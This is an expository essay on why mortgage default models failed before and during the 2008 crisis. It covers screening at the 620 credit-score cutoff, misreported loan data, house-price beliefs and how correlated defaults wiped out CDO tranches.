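If selling loans broke the default models, models should work when lenders sell few loans to private investors. Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested this in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, using millions of mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, including prime loans and loans that lenders kept. Private mortgage securitization collapsed around 2008 and hadn't recovered by the end of their sample.

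Kiefer and Mayock fitted default models to loans from one period and used them to predict defaults in another. The models' accuracy deteriorated quickly both before and after 2008. This happened with logistic regression, the standard statistical method, and with a random forest, a newer machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

Kiefer and Mayock argue that people default when, after getting the loan, they lose income or their house loses value. A credit score is useful only to the extent that it predicts who will suffer these losses and who can cope with them, and how well it does so depends on the state of the economy. They support this with a long-running survey of household finances.

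This weakens the case for securitization as *the* reason that default models fail, but it doesn't refute Rajan and colleagues' evidence, because a model can fail for more than one reason. A changing economy doesn't obviously explain the change in interest rates or the larger errors on low-documentation loans.

The two studies also give different advice. Rajan and colleagues warn that using a longer history may make matters worse, because it mixes loans from periods when lenders behaved differently. Kiefer and Mayock found that fitting logistic regression to a mix of good and bad years made it more stable, though it did little for the random forest. Both can be right, because records from a recession help a model learn how a recession affects borrowers but don't show whether lenders have since changed who gets a loan.

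### Either side of 620

Because a ten-year trend has many possible causes, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, looked for a sharper test, in which two groups of borrowers were nearly identical but one group's loans were easier to sell. They thought a credit score of 620 provided one. They argued that investors who bought subprime pools had adopted 620 as a rule of thumb and were more willing to buy loans just above it, even though a borrower with a score of 620 is hardly different from one with 619.

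They examined more than a million home purchase loans made from 2001 to 2006. Among low-documentation loans, more than twice as many securitized loans had credit scores just above 620 as just below. The loans just above 620 were 10% to 25% more likely to default within two years than those just below, though they should have been very slightly safer. That difference adds roughly half a percentage point to one point to an average default rate of 5%.

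Interest rates, loan-to-value ratios and other recorded features changed smoothly across the line. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had been less careful with the loans they could sell more easily.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that defaults jump at 620 but think Keys and colleagues have the cause wrong. The number came from Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which in the 1990s told lenders to examine applications below 620 more thoroughly but did not refuse to buy those loans. Their underwriting software, which lenders also used for loans they kept or sold to others, included the same cutoff. If these instructions led lenders to examine applicants below 620 more carefully, the loans to those applicants would default less often whether or not anybody sold them.

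Bubb and Kaufman show that when an investigation has a fixed cost, it is sensible for a lender to change its effort abruptly even if risk changes gradually. Suppose a lender makes loans of $100,000 and loses the full amount when a borrower defaults. An investigation costs $1,000 and catches half of the applicants who would default. Investigating an applicant therefore saves an average of $50,000 times the chance of default, which is more than $1,000 only if that chance is above 2%.

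The lender investigates applicants just on the risky side of that line and catches half of the future defaulters, so about 1% of these loans default. It lends to applicants just on the safe side without investigating them, and 2% of those loans default. The default rate doubles as scores cross to the safe side, even though this lender keeps every loan it makes.

The two explanations imply different patterns in the share of loans that lenders sell. Keys and colleagues' main records covered only securitized loans, so they could show a jump at a credit score of 620 in the number of loans sold, but not in the share. Bubb and Kaufman used records that included loans the lenders kept. They found that the total number of loans, the number kept and the default rate all jumped at 620, with no matching jump in the share sold.

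They also argued that even if investors did prefer loans above 620, this would make credit easier to get at 620, so lenders would approve some people there whom they would have refused at 619. These marginal borrowers would default more often even if the lender's interests were perfectly aligned with the investors'. The expansion of lending would then explain the jump in defaults without any carelessness by lenders.

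### The reply

Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two markets, one in which lenders sold loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one in which they sold to private firms. They said that only private buyers used the 620 rule, and only for low-documentation loans, so combining these loans with the rest would blur the jump in the share sold. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) reports that securitization affected lenders' decisions on low-documentation subprime loans through both the share they sold and how quickly they could sell it. It also suggests that the problem was smaller in the prime market, where buyers collected more hard information and monitored lenders more closely.

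Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, answered that the markets were not separate. Of the loans made between 2003 and 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, 18% belonged to one of those companies at one time and to a private securitizer at another. They also found jumps in defaults at the cutoff where mixing between the markets couldn't be the cause, including among jumbo loans and loans made in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down. The cutoff's effect kept growing until at least 2010, when it should have shrunk if private securitization had been driving it.

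They also objected to studying low-documentation loans on their own. Asking for documents is part of checking a borrower, and the share of low-documentation loans jumps at a credit score of 620. A researcher who studies only those loans is therefore choosing the sample by how lenders checked borrowers, which is the behavior in question.

The size of the effect is also a problem for Keys and colleagues. In the records of one lender they studied in their reply, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at 620, from over 90%, and the default rate rose by 10 points, from about 12%. Bubb and Kaufman call so large a response implausible. The comparison is a little unfair, because a lender's incentive depends on the loans it keeps. This lender kept fewer than 10% of its loans, so selling another 1.7 points reduced the share it kept by at least a sixth. It is still hard to believe that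 this would nearly double the default rate.

Bubb and Kaufman's explanation of the cutoff is better supported. It fits both the history of the 620 rule and the jumps that persisted after private buyers had gone. Their work undermines one measurement of how much securitization reduced screening, but securitization may still have reduced it. They conclude, more narrowly, that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could, to some extent, make lenders follow their instructions.

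Neither side's account supports the assumption that a model can treat new borrowers as if they were the same as old ones. Both hold that lenders examined some applicants more closely than others, and that this changed the default rate among people with nearly identical files. A score of 620 indicated a different risk of default after a detailed review than after a quick approval by software. The data given to investors didn't show how much effort lenders had put into the decision.

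The jump is also small beside the errors in the default models. Even on Keys and colleagues' reading, being just above the line added about one percentage point to the default rate, while the refitted model was wrong by 15 points for loans made in 2006. (The comparison at 620 is between loans that were easier and harder to sell. The difference between selling every loan and keeping every loan could be much larger.)

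### Lenders without a home market

Lenders can also lose information by expanding into many markets. Loutskina and Strahan (2008), in *Informed and Uninformed Investment in Housing*, compared mortgage lenders concentrated in one or a few local markets with lenders that operated in many. A lender that does most of its business in one city has good reason to understand house prices there. The concentrated lenders' share of new mortgages fell from about 18% in the early 1990s to about 4% in 2006.

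Specialists approved a larger share of applications than diversified lenders did, but they had higher profits and smaller losses on their loans. They sold about 40% of their mortgages, compared with about 65% for diversified lenders. They also sold a larger share when local house prices were about to fall, which suggests that they anticipated the falls. The diversified lenders' sales showed no such pattern. In the seven months after the crisis began in August 2007, the specialists' stock prices fell much less than those of the diversified lenders.

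Across the mortgage market, Loutskina and Strahan found no trend in the share of loans that lenders kept, but lenders who knew their markets were making fewer of the loans. The average loan could therefore get less scrutiny even if no individual lender became more careless. This explanation complements the one based on securitization.

It also complicates the advice to diversify. Spreading loans of the same quality across many regions makes them safer as a group, but a lender working in fifty cities may know less about each borrower than fifty local lenders would, and so may make worse loans. Loutskina and Strahan did not estimate how much of the housing boom this explains. They think rising prices drove out informed lenders, whose absence let prices rise further.

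### False entries in the records

Besides being incomplete, some of the recorded numbers were false, and not only in the early defaults that Fitch examined. Two later studies found false numbers in ordinary securitized loans by matching the loans with outside records.

Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, compared what sellers told investors with credit bureau data on the same borrowers. For between 7% and 14% of the loans, sellers misstated how much of the house the borrower owned, typically by not disclosing a second mortgage. Those loans had a default rate 70% higher than that of similar loans.

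An undisclosed second mortgage makes the reported loan-to-value ratio too low. Suppose a $200,000 house has a first mortgage of $160,000 and a hidden second one of $40,000. The investor sees a borrower who owes 80% of the house's value and could still sell the house for more than the debt if prices fell by 10%. The borrower actually owes 100%, so after a 10% fall the house would be worth $20,000 less than the debt.

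Piskorski and colleagues found evidence that much of the misreporting happened after the borrower's part in the loan process was over. In such cases, the lender had the correct information but investors were misinformed. The misreporting appeared in securities from every major seller, and investors did not pay less for the affected pools.

In *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?*, Griffin and Maturana (2016) also used county property records and looked for undisclosed second mortgages, false claims that the borrower would live in the house, and inflated appraisals. About 48% of the loans had at least one of these signs, and those loans were 51% more likely to become delinquent. The signs were about as common in loans with full documentation as in loans with low documentation, so asking for more paperwork gave little protection against these particular falsehoods.

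The 48% is much higher than the figure from Piskorski and colleagues mainly because it includes high appraisals. Griffin and Maturana compared appraisals with a computer's estimate of the house's value, which can be wrong for an unusual house, so a high appraisal is a weaker sign of dishonesty than a second mortgage that appears in the county's records but not in the seller's. Neither study measured false incomes, which are harder to catch because credit reports and property deeds don't record what a person earns.

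False entries affect a default model in the same way as missing interviews. If misreporting had always been equally common, a model fitted to old loans would have allowed for it without anyone noticing, because the defaults it caused would already be in the data. The model predicts too few defaults when misreporting becomes more common, or when falling house prices make a hidden debt matter more than it used to.

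### The cutoff and car loans since the crisis

Until 2008, Fannie Mae had no minimum credit score and used 620 as a signal to look harder. It then introduced a minimum, with exceptions for some loans that a person had reviewed. In November 2025, it dropped the 620 minimum for loans that go through its underwriting software, but kept a minimum for loans underwritten by hand. The software makes its own assessment from the borrower's credit history and other data, which is far more information than a single score, but it still has to learn from borrowers whom lenders accepted in earlier years.

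Subprime lending has continued in the car market, where lenders also securitize their loans. In October 2025, Fitch reported that 6.65% of subprime borrowers in the car loan pools it tracked were at least 60 days behind, the highest share since its records began in the early 1990s. A month earlier, Tricolor, a Texas company that sold used cars and lent to buyers with little or no credit history, had filed for bankruptcy.

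Tricolor's collapse is at best a partial parallel. In December 2025, federal prosecutors charged its founder with fraud, alleging that the company had pledged the same loans to more than one lender and altered records to make bad loans look acceptable. The alleged alterations resemble the hidden second mortgages of the 2000s in that the false information came from the seller. But pledging one loan twice deceives a creditor about who owns the loan, which is unrelated to whether the car buyers resembled earlier ones.

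The record share of late payments doesn't settle that question either. It could mean that lenders had begun lending to riskier people with the same credit scores, or that high car prices and interest rates had strained borrowers much like earlier ones. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to compare car borrowers from different years who had the same recorded numbers and faced the same conditions, as Demyanyk and Van Hemert did with mortgage borrowers.

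## Was the mistake about borrowers or about house prices?

When Uday Rajan and colleagues added the actual path of house prices to their refitted default model, its error on 2006 loans fell by more than half, with no new information about the borrowers. Lenders and investors may therefore have judged borrowers fairly well and made their largest mistake about house prices.

Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, make the strongest case for this view. They argue that nearly everyone in the market, including bankers, expected house prices to keep rising and made decisions that were sensible given that belief. A lender who expects struggling borrowers to be able to sell at a profit has little reason to care about their incomes or credit scores. The paper rejects the popular story that brokers and bankers knowingly passed bad loans to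 naive investors.

If this is right, the costly assumption was that borrowers would default independently of one another. It would have mattered much less whether new borrowers resembled earlier ones.

### Familiar kinds of loans

Foote and colleagues base their case on twelve facts about the mortgage market. Several show that the loans people later blamed were not new. Low-documentation loans made up 30% to 35% of the mortgages that Fannie Mae insured in 1990. A third of new mortgages in California in 1996 let borrowers pay less than the interest due and add the difference to their debt. In the late 1960s, military veterans with government-backed loans put down an average of about 2% of the price. In the 1950s, mortgage companies were already making loans in order to sell them.

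Lenders can still combine old features in new ways. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009), an earlier study that shares two authors with this one, reports on subprime loans with incomplete documentation to borrowers who had little of their own money in the house. These loans grew from essentially none of subprime lending in 2001 to almost 20% by the end of 2006.

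Payment increases do not seem to explain why borrowers defaulted together, and the evidence for this is harder to dispute. The 2/28 loans in a pool all became more expensive at about the same time, but of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010, only 12% had a higher monthly payment when they first fell behind than when they took out the loan. For 84%, the payment had not changed. Among subprime loans made from 2005 to 2007, 53% of the 2/28s fell at least 90 days behind, compared with 48% of the loans whose rate never changed.

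Foote and colleagues also argue that investors knew what they were buying. Issuers labeled low-documentation loans as such and published monthly records of every loan, and investors could buy software that calculated what each tranche would receive under any forecast of defaults. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could have analyzed the securities, but a weaker one to the evidence of false entries, because investors could not learn about an undisclosed second mortgage from the labels.

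### Five paths for house prices

In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated losses on pools of recent subprime loans for five possible paths of house prices. They also gave each path a probability:

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year for the life of the pool | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | Up 8% a year for the life of the pool | 15% | 3.2% |
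| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

House prices over the next three years did slightly worse than in the meltdown scenario. By 2012, analysts expected losses of about 22% on a comparable group of securities. Lehman's analysts had therefore understood fairly well what a fall in prices would do to subprime pools, but they thought there was only a 1-in-20 chance of one.

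Weighting each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of 6.0%. If the analysts had given the meltdown a 25% chance and scaled down the other probabilities in proportion, the expected loss would have risen only to 8.3%, which a somewhat higher interest rate could have covered. But the chance of a 17% loss would have been five times as high. In the New Century pool, a loss of that size, before counting the spare interest, would have wiped out every tranche rated A+ or lower and more than half of the layer above. So a buyer of those tranches needed an accurate probability for the meltdown much more than an accurate expected loss.

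Analysts at other banks saw the same connection. In April 2006, JPMorgan's analysts found that 20% of loans were delinquent in Greeley, Colorado, where house prices had risen only 6% since the borrowers took out their loans, compared with 2% in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88%. Gerardi and colleagues extended JPMorgan's estimates to a 20% fall in prices and got an estimated delinquency rate of 35%. The actual rate on comparable loans was 39%.

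Analysts at another bank wrote in December 2005 that the risk of a national fall in house prices "appears remote", since prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. A rival bank's analysts pointed out that, adjusted for inflation, prices had fallen in some years. The hedge fund manager John Paulson, who had never traded mortgages, concluded that prices would have to fall almost 40% to return to their earlier trend. After inflation, they had risen 1.4% a year from 1975 to 2000 and more than 7% a year over the next five years. He bet against subprime securities and made $15 billion.

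Foote and colleagues call Lehman's base forecast optimistic by historical standards and the two higher ones almost euphoric. They argue that people acted sensibly given their beliefs about prices, but they do not defend those beliefs.

The good forecasts had one important exception. In September 2005, Standard & Poor's modeled a 30% fall in house prices for half of a mortgage pool and a 10% fall for the other half. It predicted losses of 5.8% and no defaults or downgrades among investment-grade tranches. Analysts at one bank objected that their loss estimate for the same scenario was more than twice as high. Standard & Poor's had considered a severe fall in prices but badly underestimated how borrowers would respond. Its mistake mattered more than one by a bank's analysts would have, because its ratings helped determine how large the AAA tranches could be.

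The reports are also uncertain evidence of what investors believed. They came from five banks that dealt in mortgage securities, and a fund manager could buy those securities without accepting the banks' forecasts. Calomiris (2008) thinks a conflict of interest between fund managers and their clients best explains the unwise purchases. This explanation is close to Raghuram Rajan's warning about pay, and it could hold even if nobody was optimistic about house prices.

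Even within one bank, knowledge of the shared risk factor did not reach everyone who needed it. In 2005, mortgage analysts at UBS published estimates showing that a small fall in house prices would wipe out the BBB tranches of subprime securities. Meanwhile, UBS was creating CDOs from such tranches and investing in them. According to Foote and colleagues, the bank's CDO analysts estimated correlations from past market prices, which came from a period when house prices had not fallen nationally. MacKenzie found a similar division of labor at the rating agencies. The CDO analysts needed to ask their colleagues what would happen to all the tranches at once, rather than get a better description of the borrowers.

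### Forecasting from the records of 2004

Gerardi and colleagues separate the two possible mistakes with a simple equation. If f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time, then

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt.

The growth in foreclosures equals their sensitivity to house prices multiplied by the change in house prices. An investor could be wrong about the sensitivity or the price change. To see whether investors could have known the sensitivity, Gerardi and colleagues fitted models to data that existed at the end of 2004.

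They began by checking how much the recorded features of the loans had changed. Of the subprime loans made from 1999 to 2004, 4.60% defaulted within a year, compared with 9.28% of those made in 2005 and 2006. A model fitted to the earlier loans predicted a default rate of 4.55% for the later ones, almost exactly the earlier rate. A model fitted to the later loans predicted 9.30% for the earlier ones. Judging by these features, the two groups were about equally risky, so changes in the features could not explain why the default rate had doubled.

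The comparison makes the later borrowers look slightly safer than they were. Their average interest rate was 8.0%, compared with 8.4% for the earlier group, and in the model a lower rate indicates a safer borrower. Lenders were charging less for risk in the later years, so part of the apparent safety came from cheaper credit. By the model's estimates, though, this effect is only about 0.4 percentage points.

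The unexplained doubling could have come from falling house prices or from borrowers who were riskier in ways the records did not show. Gerardi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had separated the two. They favor house prices as the explanation, but their models often predicted too few defaults even when given the actual prices.

Some of the shortfall arose because lenders' records counted refinanced loans as repaid. If a homeowner refinances a subprime loan twice and then loses the house, those records show two successes and one failure, but counting by homeowner gives one failure in one attempt.

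Gerardi and colleagues also used property records from Massachusetts, which track owners and go back to 1990. House prices there fell by more than 20% between 1988 and 1992, so the records showed what homeowners do in a slump. A model fitted to all the years from 1990 to 2004 did worse than one fitted only to the boom years from 2000, even though its data included the slump. Given the actual path of house prices, it predicted only a third of the foreclosures, by the end of 2007, among people who had bought homes with subprime loans in 2005. The model fitted to the boom years predicted more than 60%.

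An analyst forecasting foreclosures in 2007 gained more from a few years of data on similar borrowers than from a decade that included a housing slump, because few people in Massachusetts bought a home with a subprime loan in the 1990s. Those who did so between 1990 and 2004 were about 3.4 times as likely to lose their home as other buyers with similar equity. The figure was 5.5 in the records from 2000 to 2004, and 7.3 with data up to 2007.

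This counts against explaining the mistake by house prices alone. Investors who knew the future path of prices would have expected a large rise in foreclosures, as Gerardi and colleagues say. But they would not have known how large the rise would be for loans made in 2005, because the people who borrowed that year differed from those in the records.

### Learning the wrong lesson from calm years

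It may seem careless to give a national fall in prices a 5% chance. Kojucharov, Martin and colleagues (2008), in *The Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, show how investors could have reached such a belief by reasoning correctly from the defaults they saw. In their model, each borrower has a level of financial distress, x, which changes every month:

new x = old x + c + (1 − ω)ε + ωη.

Here c is a steady drift, ε is the borrower's own luck and η is a shock that hits every borrower, such as a change in house prices. The borrower defaults if x rises to 1 and pays off the loan early if x falls to 0. The weight ω determines how much of the risk is shared, and it is the only part of the equation's design that investors don't know.

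Suppose the weight must be either 0.2 or 0.8. With a small adjustment to the size of the individual shocks, both values give the same average default rate, so investors can distinguish them only by how much the rate varies. According to the model, the defaults and early repayments on loans made in 2003 had a probability of about 67% if the weight was 0.2 and 29% if it was 0.8. An investor who began with a 25% belief in the low weight should then raise it to

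0.25 × 0.67 / (0.25 × 0.67 + 0.75 × 0.29),

or a little over 43%. The next year's loans did about equally well, and the investor's belief rose to 62%. Loans made in 2005 did somewhat worse, but their record was still slightly more probable with the low weight, so the belief edged up to 63%.

For loans made in 2006, the simulated default rate after two years never got much above half the actual rate in 10,000 simulations with the low weight. The probability the investor gave to the low weight fell to zero, and investors stopped buying subprime securities. Kojucharov and colleagues had set the true weight at 0.8, so for three years their investors had grown more confident in a weight that was too low, even though they followed the rules of probability.

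The model explains the sudden collapse well, but real investors knew more than the ones in it. They could see house prices rising, and their banks' analysts told them that this was why so few borrowers defaulted. Someone who understood that would have learned very little from 2003 and 2004 about what happens when prices fall. The true weight of 0.8 also doesn't fully account for 2006. Only about one simulation in a thousand had defaults that high, so Kojucharov and colleagues had to make the shared shock larger to match the actual figures.

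They also tested whether weaker borrowers alone could explain 2006. Making every borrower's starting position 5% worse had little effect. Making it 25% worse produced nearly enough defaults, but it also cut the number of borrowers who paid off their loans early to less than half the actual figure. They concluded that looser lending standards could not have been the whole cause.

That result depends on every borrower getting worse by the same amount. If lenders had instead added a minority of very weak borrowers to an otherwise unchanged group, many of the weak borrowers could have defaulted while the rest kept refinancing. The test is therefore stronger evidence against a general decline in quality than against the arrival of a new kind of borrower.

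### How price beliefs change who gets a loan

Brueckner, Calem and Nakamura (2011) argue in *Subprime Mortgages and the Housing Bubble* that house prices and borrowers affected each other. In their model, a borrower defaults when the debt exceeds the value of the house by more than the borrower would lose by defaulting. Those losses include a damaged credit record, moving expenses and any guilt, and they are smaller for people whose credit is already poor.

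Suppose a lender lends the full $200,000 price of a house and needs to get back $210,000 on average a year later to cover its costs. The borrower's income limits the repayment to $220,000. By then, the house will be worth either $240,000 or $160,000.

A borrower who would lose $70,000 by defaulting pays whether the house price rises or falls, so the lender is always willing to make the loan. A borrower who would lose only $20,000 defaults if the price falls, and the lender gets a house worth $160,000. If the lender thinks prices have a 75% chance of rising, it expects to get back $205,000 from this borrower and refuses the loan. If it thinks the chance is 90%, it expects $214,000 from the same borrower and approves the loan.

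The newly approved borrowers then bid for houses, which raises prices. If lenders expect prices to keep rising, they will approve still weaker borrowers. Brueckner and colleagues used state records from 2001 to 2008 to test whether the credit scores of new borrowers fell after house prices had risen quickly. They call their supporting evidence suggestive rather than definitive, partly because new lending also raises prices, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

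Foote and colleagues likewise think optimism about prices changed who borrowed. A household with savings can put more money into housing by selling bonds, but one without savings has to borrow. Lenders also had more reason to change their minds about poorer borrowers, because rising prices made subprime loans look far safer but could hardly reduce the expected losses on prime loans, which were already tiny.

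They disagree with Brueckner and colleagues about whether the lending drove prices up. They see little evidence that credit caused the bubble, and they admit that they can't explain why it started. Gerardi and colleagues take no position. Their equation treats the change in house prices as given, so it cannot show whether new borrowers helped to cause it. If new borrowers did help, a lender could have assessed every applicant correctly at current prices and still have missed the danger, because those prices depended partly on lenders continuing to approve new borrowers.

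### Which borrowers drove the boom?

How much new borrowers could have contributed depends on their share of the new credit. Mian and Sufi (2009), in *The Consequences of Mortgage Credit Expansion*, compared zip codes and found that lending grew fastest where many residents had low credit scores in 1996, even though incomes there were growing more slowly than elsewhere. Kojucharov and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper, which found that the largest lending booms came in areas where lenders had turned down the most applicants in the mid-1990s.

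Optimism about house prices could explain this too, so Mian and Sufi looked separately at places where builders can easily add houses, which should keep prices from rising much. As Brueckner and colleagues describe the result, prices in those places rose no faster in low-score zip codes than in others. Mian and Sufi concluded that price expectations could not have been the only reason for the faster growth in lending. (The test assumes that expectations were sensible. A buyer in a city with plenty of spare land might still have expected prices to soar.)

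Studies of individual borrowers, however, found that the borrowing and defaults extended well beyond subprime borrowers. *Loan Originations and Defaults in the Mortgage Crisis* (Adelino, Schoar and Severino, 2016) found that mortgage lending increased at all levels of income and credit score, and that middle-income, high-income and prime borrowers accounted for a growing share of delinquencies in the crisis. *Credit Growth and the Financial Crisis* (Albanesi, De Giorgi and Nosal, 2017) used credit records to find that debt grew mainly among prime borrowers, and attributed most of the rise in mortgage defaults to people who owned investment property. *A New Look at the U.S. Foreclosure Crisis* (Ferreira and Gyourko, 2015) found that subprime borrowers lost more homes than prime borrowers only at the start of the bust.

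These findings can all be correct, because the people who take out mortgages in a zip code are not a cross-section of its residents. Imagine a zip code where the average household earns $40,000 and incomes are barely growing. In 2002, 50 buyers earning $50,000 borrow $150,000 each. In 2005, 100 buyers earning $60,000 borrow $180,000 each. Every buyer has borrowed exactly three times their income, yet the zip code's figures look like reckless lending to the poor, because total lending has risen from $7.5 million to $18 million while residents' incomes have stagnated.

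That depends on the stated incomes being true. If the buyers in 2005 really earned $50,000 and exaggerated on their applications, they borrowed 3.6 times their income, and the individual records are the misleading ones. Mian and Sufi (2017) made this objection in *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications*. They found that in zip codes with low credit scores, incomes on mortgage applications had grown much faster than those on tax returns. The objection is strong against studies that rely on stated income, but it does not affect Albanesi and colleagues' results on credit scores.

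Those results depend on when the score is measured. Many people have low scores at 25 because they have hardly borrowed yet, and some of them have good scores and a first mortgage by 31. Sorting people by their 1999 scores therefore shows that the low-score group borrowed heavily by 2005, but many of the same people count as prime if they are sorted by their scores just before they borrowed. Albanesi and colleagues argue that earlier studies mistook this ordinary effect of age for an expansion of subprime credit. The later score better reflects what a lender knew when it approved the loan, though a score can also rise because easy credit has helped someone keep up with old debts.

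The large number of defaults among prime borrowers is good evidence for a shared risk factor. Many of these borrowers would have qualified for a mortgage in any year, so a change in who could get a loan does not explain their defaults. The zip code evidence shows that lending expanded in places with weaker borrowers, but not that those borrowers accounted for most of the foreclosures.

Suppose a fall in house prices raises the default rate from 10% to 30% among 1,000 subprime borrowers and from 1% to 5% among 9,000 prime borrowers. Subprime defaults rise by 200 and prime defaults by 360. Refusing every subprime applicant would have prevented fewer than half of the defaults, unless it had also kept house prices from rising and falling so far. But investors in a subprime pool, who own none of the prime loans, face a default rate of 30%.

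## Where did the losses fall, and had the risk been spread?

Even if 30% of the mortgages in a pool default, the holders of its AAA tranches may lose nothing. If each default loses half of what the borrower owed, the pool loses 15% of its principal. That wipes out the most junior tranches, but in an average subprime pool the AAA tranches lost nothing until losses passed 23%, according to *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012).

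AAA subprime tranches did in fact come through the crisis with small losses. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that by December 2013 they had lost an average of 0.42% of their principal. That is a lot for a AAA security, as Ospina and Uhlig acknowledge, but these were still the safest mortgage securities without government backing. AAA securities of all loan types lost a little over 2%, so those backed by prime and Alt-A loans must have lost more than that between them. (The figure of 2.2% sometimes quoted for prime loans alone appears to be this overall average.)

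In a 2014 article with Eric Loken, the statistician Andrew Gelman used these securities to illustrate bad bets that people mistook for safe ones. In *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited*, he quotes the finding and concedes that, if it is right, he chose a poor example.

### What protected the AAA tranches

The rating agencies expected many subprime borrowers to default, so they required a thick layer of junior tranches to absorb losses first. They expected far fewer defaults among prime and Alt-A borrowers, and the junior tranches in those pools averaged only 6% of principal. If such a pool lost 10% of its principal, the junior tranches would absorb the first 6 points. The AAA holders, who owned the other 94% of the pool, would bear the remaining 4 points and lose about 4.3% of their money. A subprime pool could lose 20% of its principal without any loss to its AAA holders.

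At this level, the structure protected the investors at the top. Defaults were correlated and the newer borrowers were riskier than the models predicted, but the cushion was large enough to absorb the losses from both errors.

The AAA tranches may have had little room to spare. The 22% loss that analysts expected by 2012 on pools like those Lehman had studied was just below the average cushion of 23%. Spare interest from the mortgages gave some further protection. But if losses after counting that interest had reached 30%, a AAA tranche with a 23% cushion would have lost about 9% of its principal.

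Government policy probably helped keep losses below that level. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 5.25% in September 2007 to nearly zero by the end of 2008, which spared many borrowers with 2/28 loans most of the payment increases in their contracts. The Fed also bought large amounts of government-backed mortgage securities, which lowered the cost of new mortgages and supported house prices. Nobody knows how much larger the losses would have been without this support, so the 0.42% figure is weaker evidence that the tranches would have survived on their own.

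The figure also depends on when the losses are measured. Readers commenting on Gelman's post pointed out that nobody in 2009 could be sure the losses would stop short of the AAA tranches. A pension fund that could wait until 2013 lost very little, but a bank that needed cash in 2009 had to sell at whatever price it could get.

### The second pool

CDOs did far worse. Cordell and his co-authors, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, identified 727 CDOs of mortgage and other asset-backed securities, which banks had issued between 1999 and 2007 for a total of $641 billion. They expected investors to lose $420 billion of this, or 65%. The losses reached the top of the structure:

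| CDO tranches | Average loss of principal |
|---|---|
| Senior AAA | 55% |
| Junior AAA | 80% |
| Below AAA | More than 90% |

By March 2011, 71% of the losses had occurred. Cordell and colleagues estimated the rest by valuing the securities that the surviving CDOs still held, partly from market prices. Those prices may have been too low. *Asymmetric Information and the Death of ABS CDOs* (Beltran, Cordell and Thomas, 2013) reports that trading in some securities had practically ceased, and that the few sales appeared to be well below the securities' intrinsic value. But even if the remaining CDOs had lost nothing more, investors would have lost almost half of the $641 billion.

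CDOs issued between 1999 and 2003 lost 20% to 29%, compared with 84% for those issued in 2007. The earlier ones were diversified. In 1999 and 2000, mortgage-related securities made up only 21% of their assets, and the rest included claims on aircraft leases and loans to franchise restaurants. Many of those other assets did badly in the 2001 recession, while housing did well. A Moody's analyst later wrote that the industry had learned to distrust "diversification just for diversification's sake". Managers moved into the mortgage securities that had just performed well, and by 2006 subprime securities and other CDOs dominated the pools.

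### Why the BBB tranches did not protect one another

The cushion under a typical CDO's junior AAA tranche was 25%, slightly more than the 23% under the AAA tranches of a subprime pool. But the CDO's cushion had to absorb losses on BBB tranches rather than on mortgages. When a homeowner defaults, the lender can sell the house and usually recovers part of the debt, but a BBB tranche is so thin that a small further rise in mortgage losses can take it from full repayment to nothing.

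On average, a BBB tranche was worthless once its mortgage pool had lost 8%. Early in 2007, forecasters generally expected subprime pools to lose between 3% and 5%. Cordell and colleagues calculate that losses would have had to be five to eight times the expected level to reach the AAA tranches of a subprime pool. A CDO built from BBB tranches would become worthless at only 1.5 to 2.5 times the expected losses if those tranches all failed together.

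Take a CDO that owns 100 BBB tranches from 100 mortgage pools. Each tranche starts to lose principal when its own pool has lost 5% and is worthless at 8%. The CDO's AAA tranche has a cushion of 25%. If all the mortgage pools lose the same amount, the results are:

| Loss on each mortgage pool | Loss on each BBB tranche | Loss on the CDO's AAA tranche |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 6% | 33% | 11% |
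| 7% | 67% | 56% |
| 8% | 100% | 100% |

A rise of three percentage points in mortgage losses can take a AAA tranche from paying in full to paying nothing. The AAA tranches of the original mortgage pools, which have a 23% cushion, lose nothing in any row of the table.

The CDO's AAA tranche would lose money only if more than 25 of the CDO's 100 BBB tranches became worthless. If each BBB tranche had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of such a loss would be about four in a million. If they all failed in the same circumstances, it would be 10%, however many BBB tranches the CDO owned.

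The losses were also spread evenly among the layers, as one would expect if most of the collateral failed at once. In 2008, *ABS CDO Losses and Valuation* predicted that 99% of the BBB tranches and 86% of the senior AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs from 2006 and 2007 would default, even though the senior tranches were first in line for repayment.

### The securities that went into CDOs

Correlation is only part of the explanation, because CDO makers did not choose BBB securities at random. In *Lemons and CDOs*, Faltin-Traeger and Mayer (2012) compared the securities in 528 CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007 with securities that had the same initial ratings but were in none of these CDOs. The rating agencies later downgraded the CDO securities at least twice as severely.

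The chosen securities had paid higher interest from the start, which suggests that investors considered them riskier. But Faltin-Traeger and Mayer found that downgrades were 50% to 100% more severe for securities in CDOs, even after allowing for the interest and other visible features. An analyst who treated all BBB securities as interchangeable would have underestimated both how often those in a CDO would fail and how often they would fail together. The comparison doesn't show whether the CDO makers knew they were choosing the worst ones.

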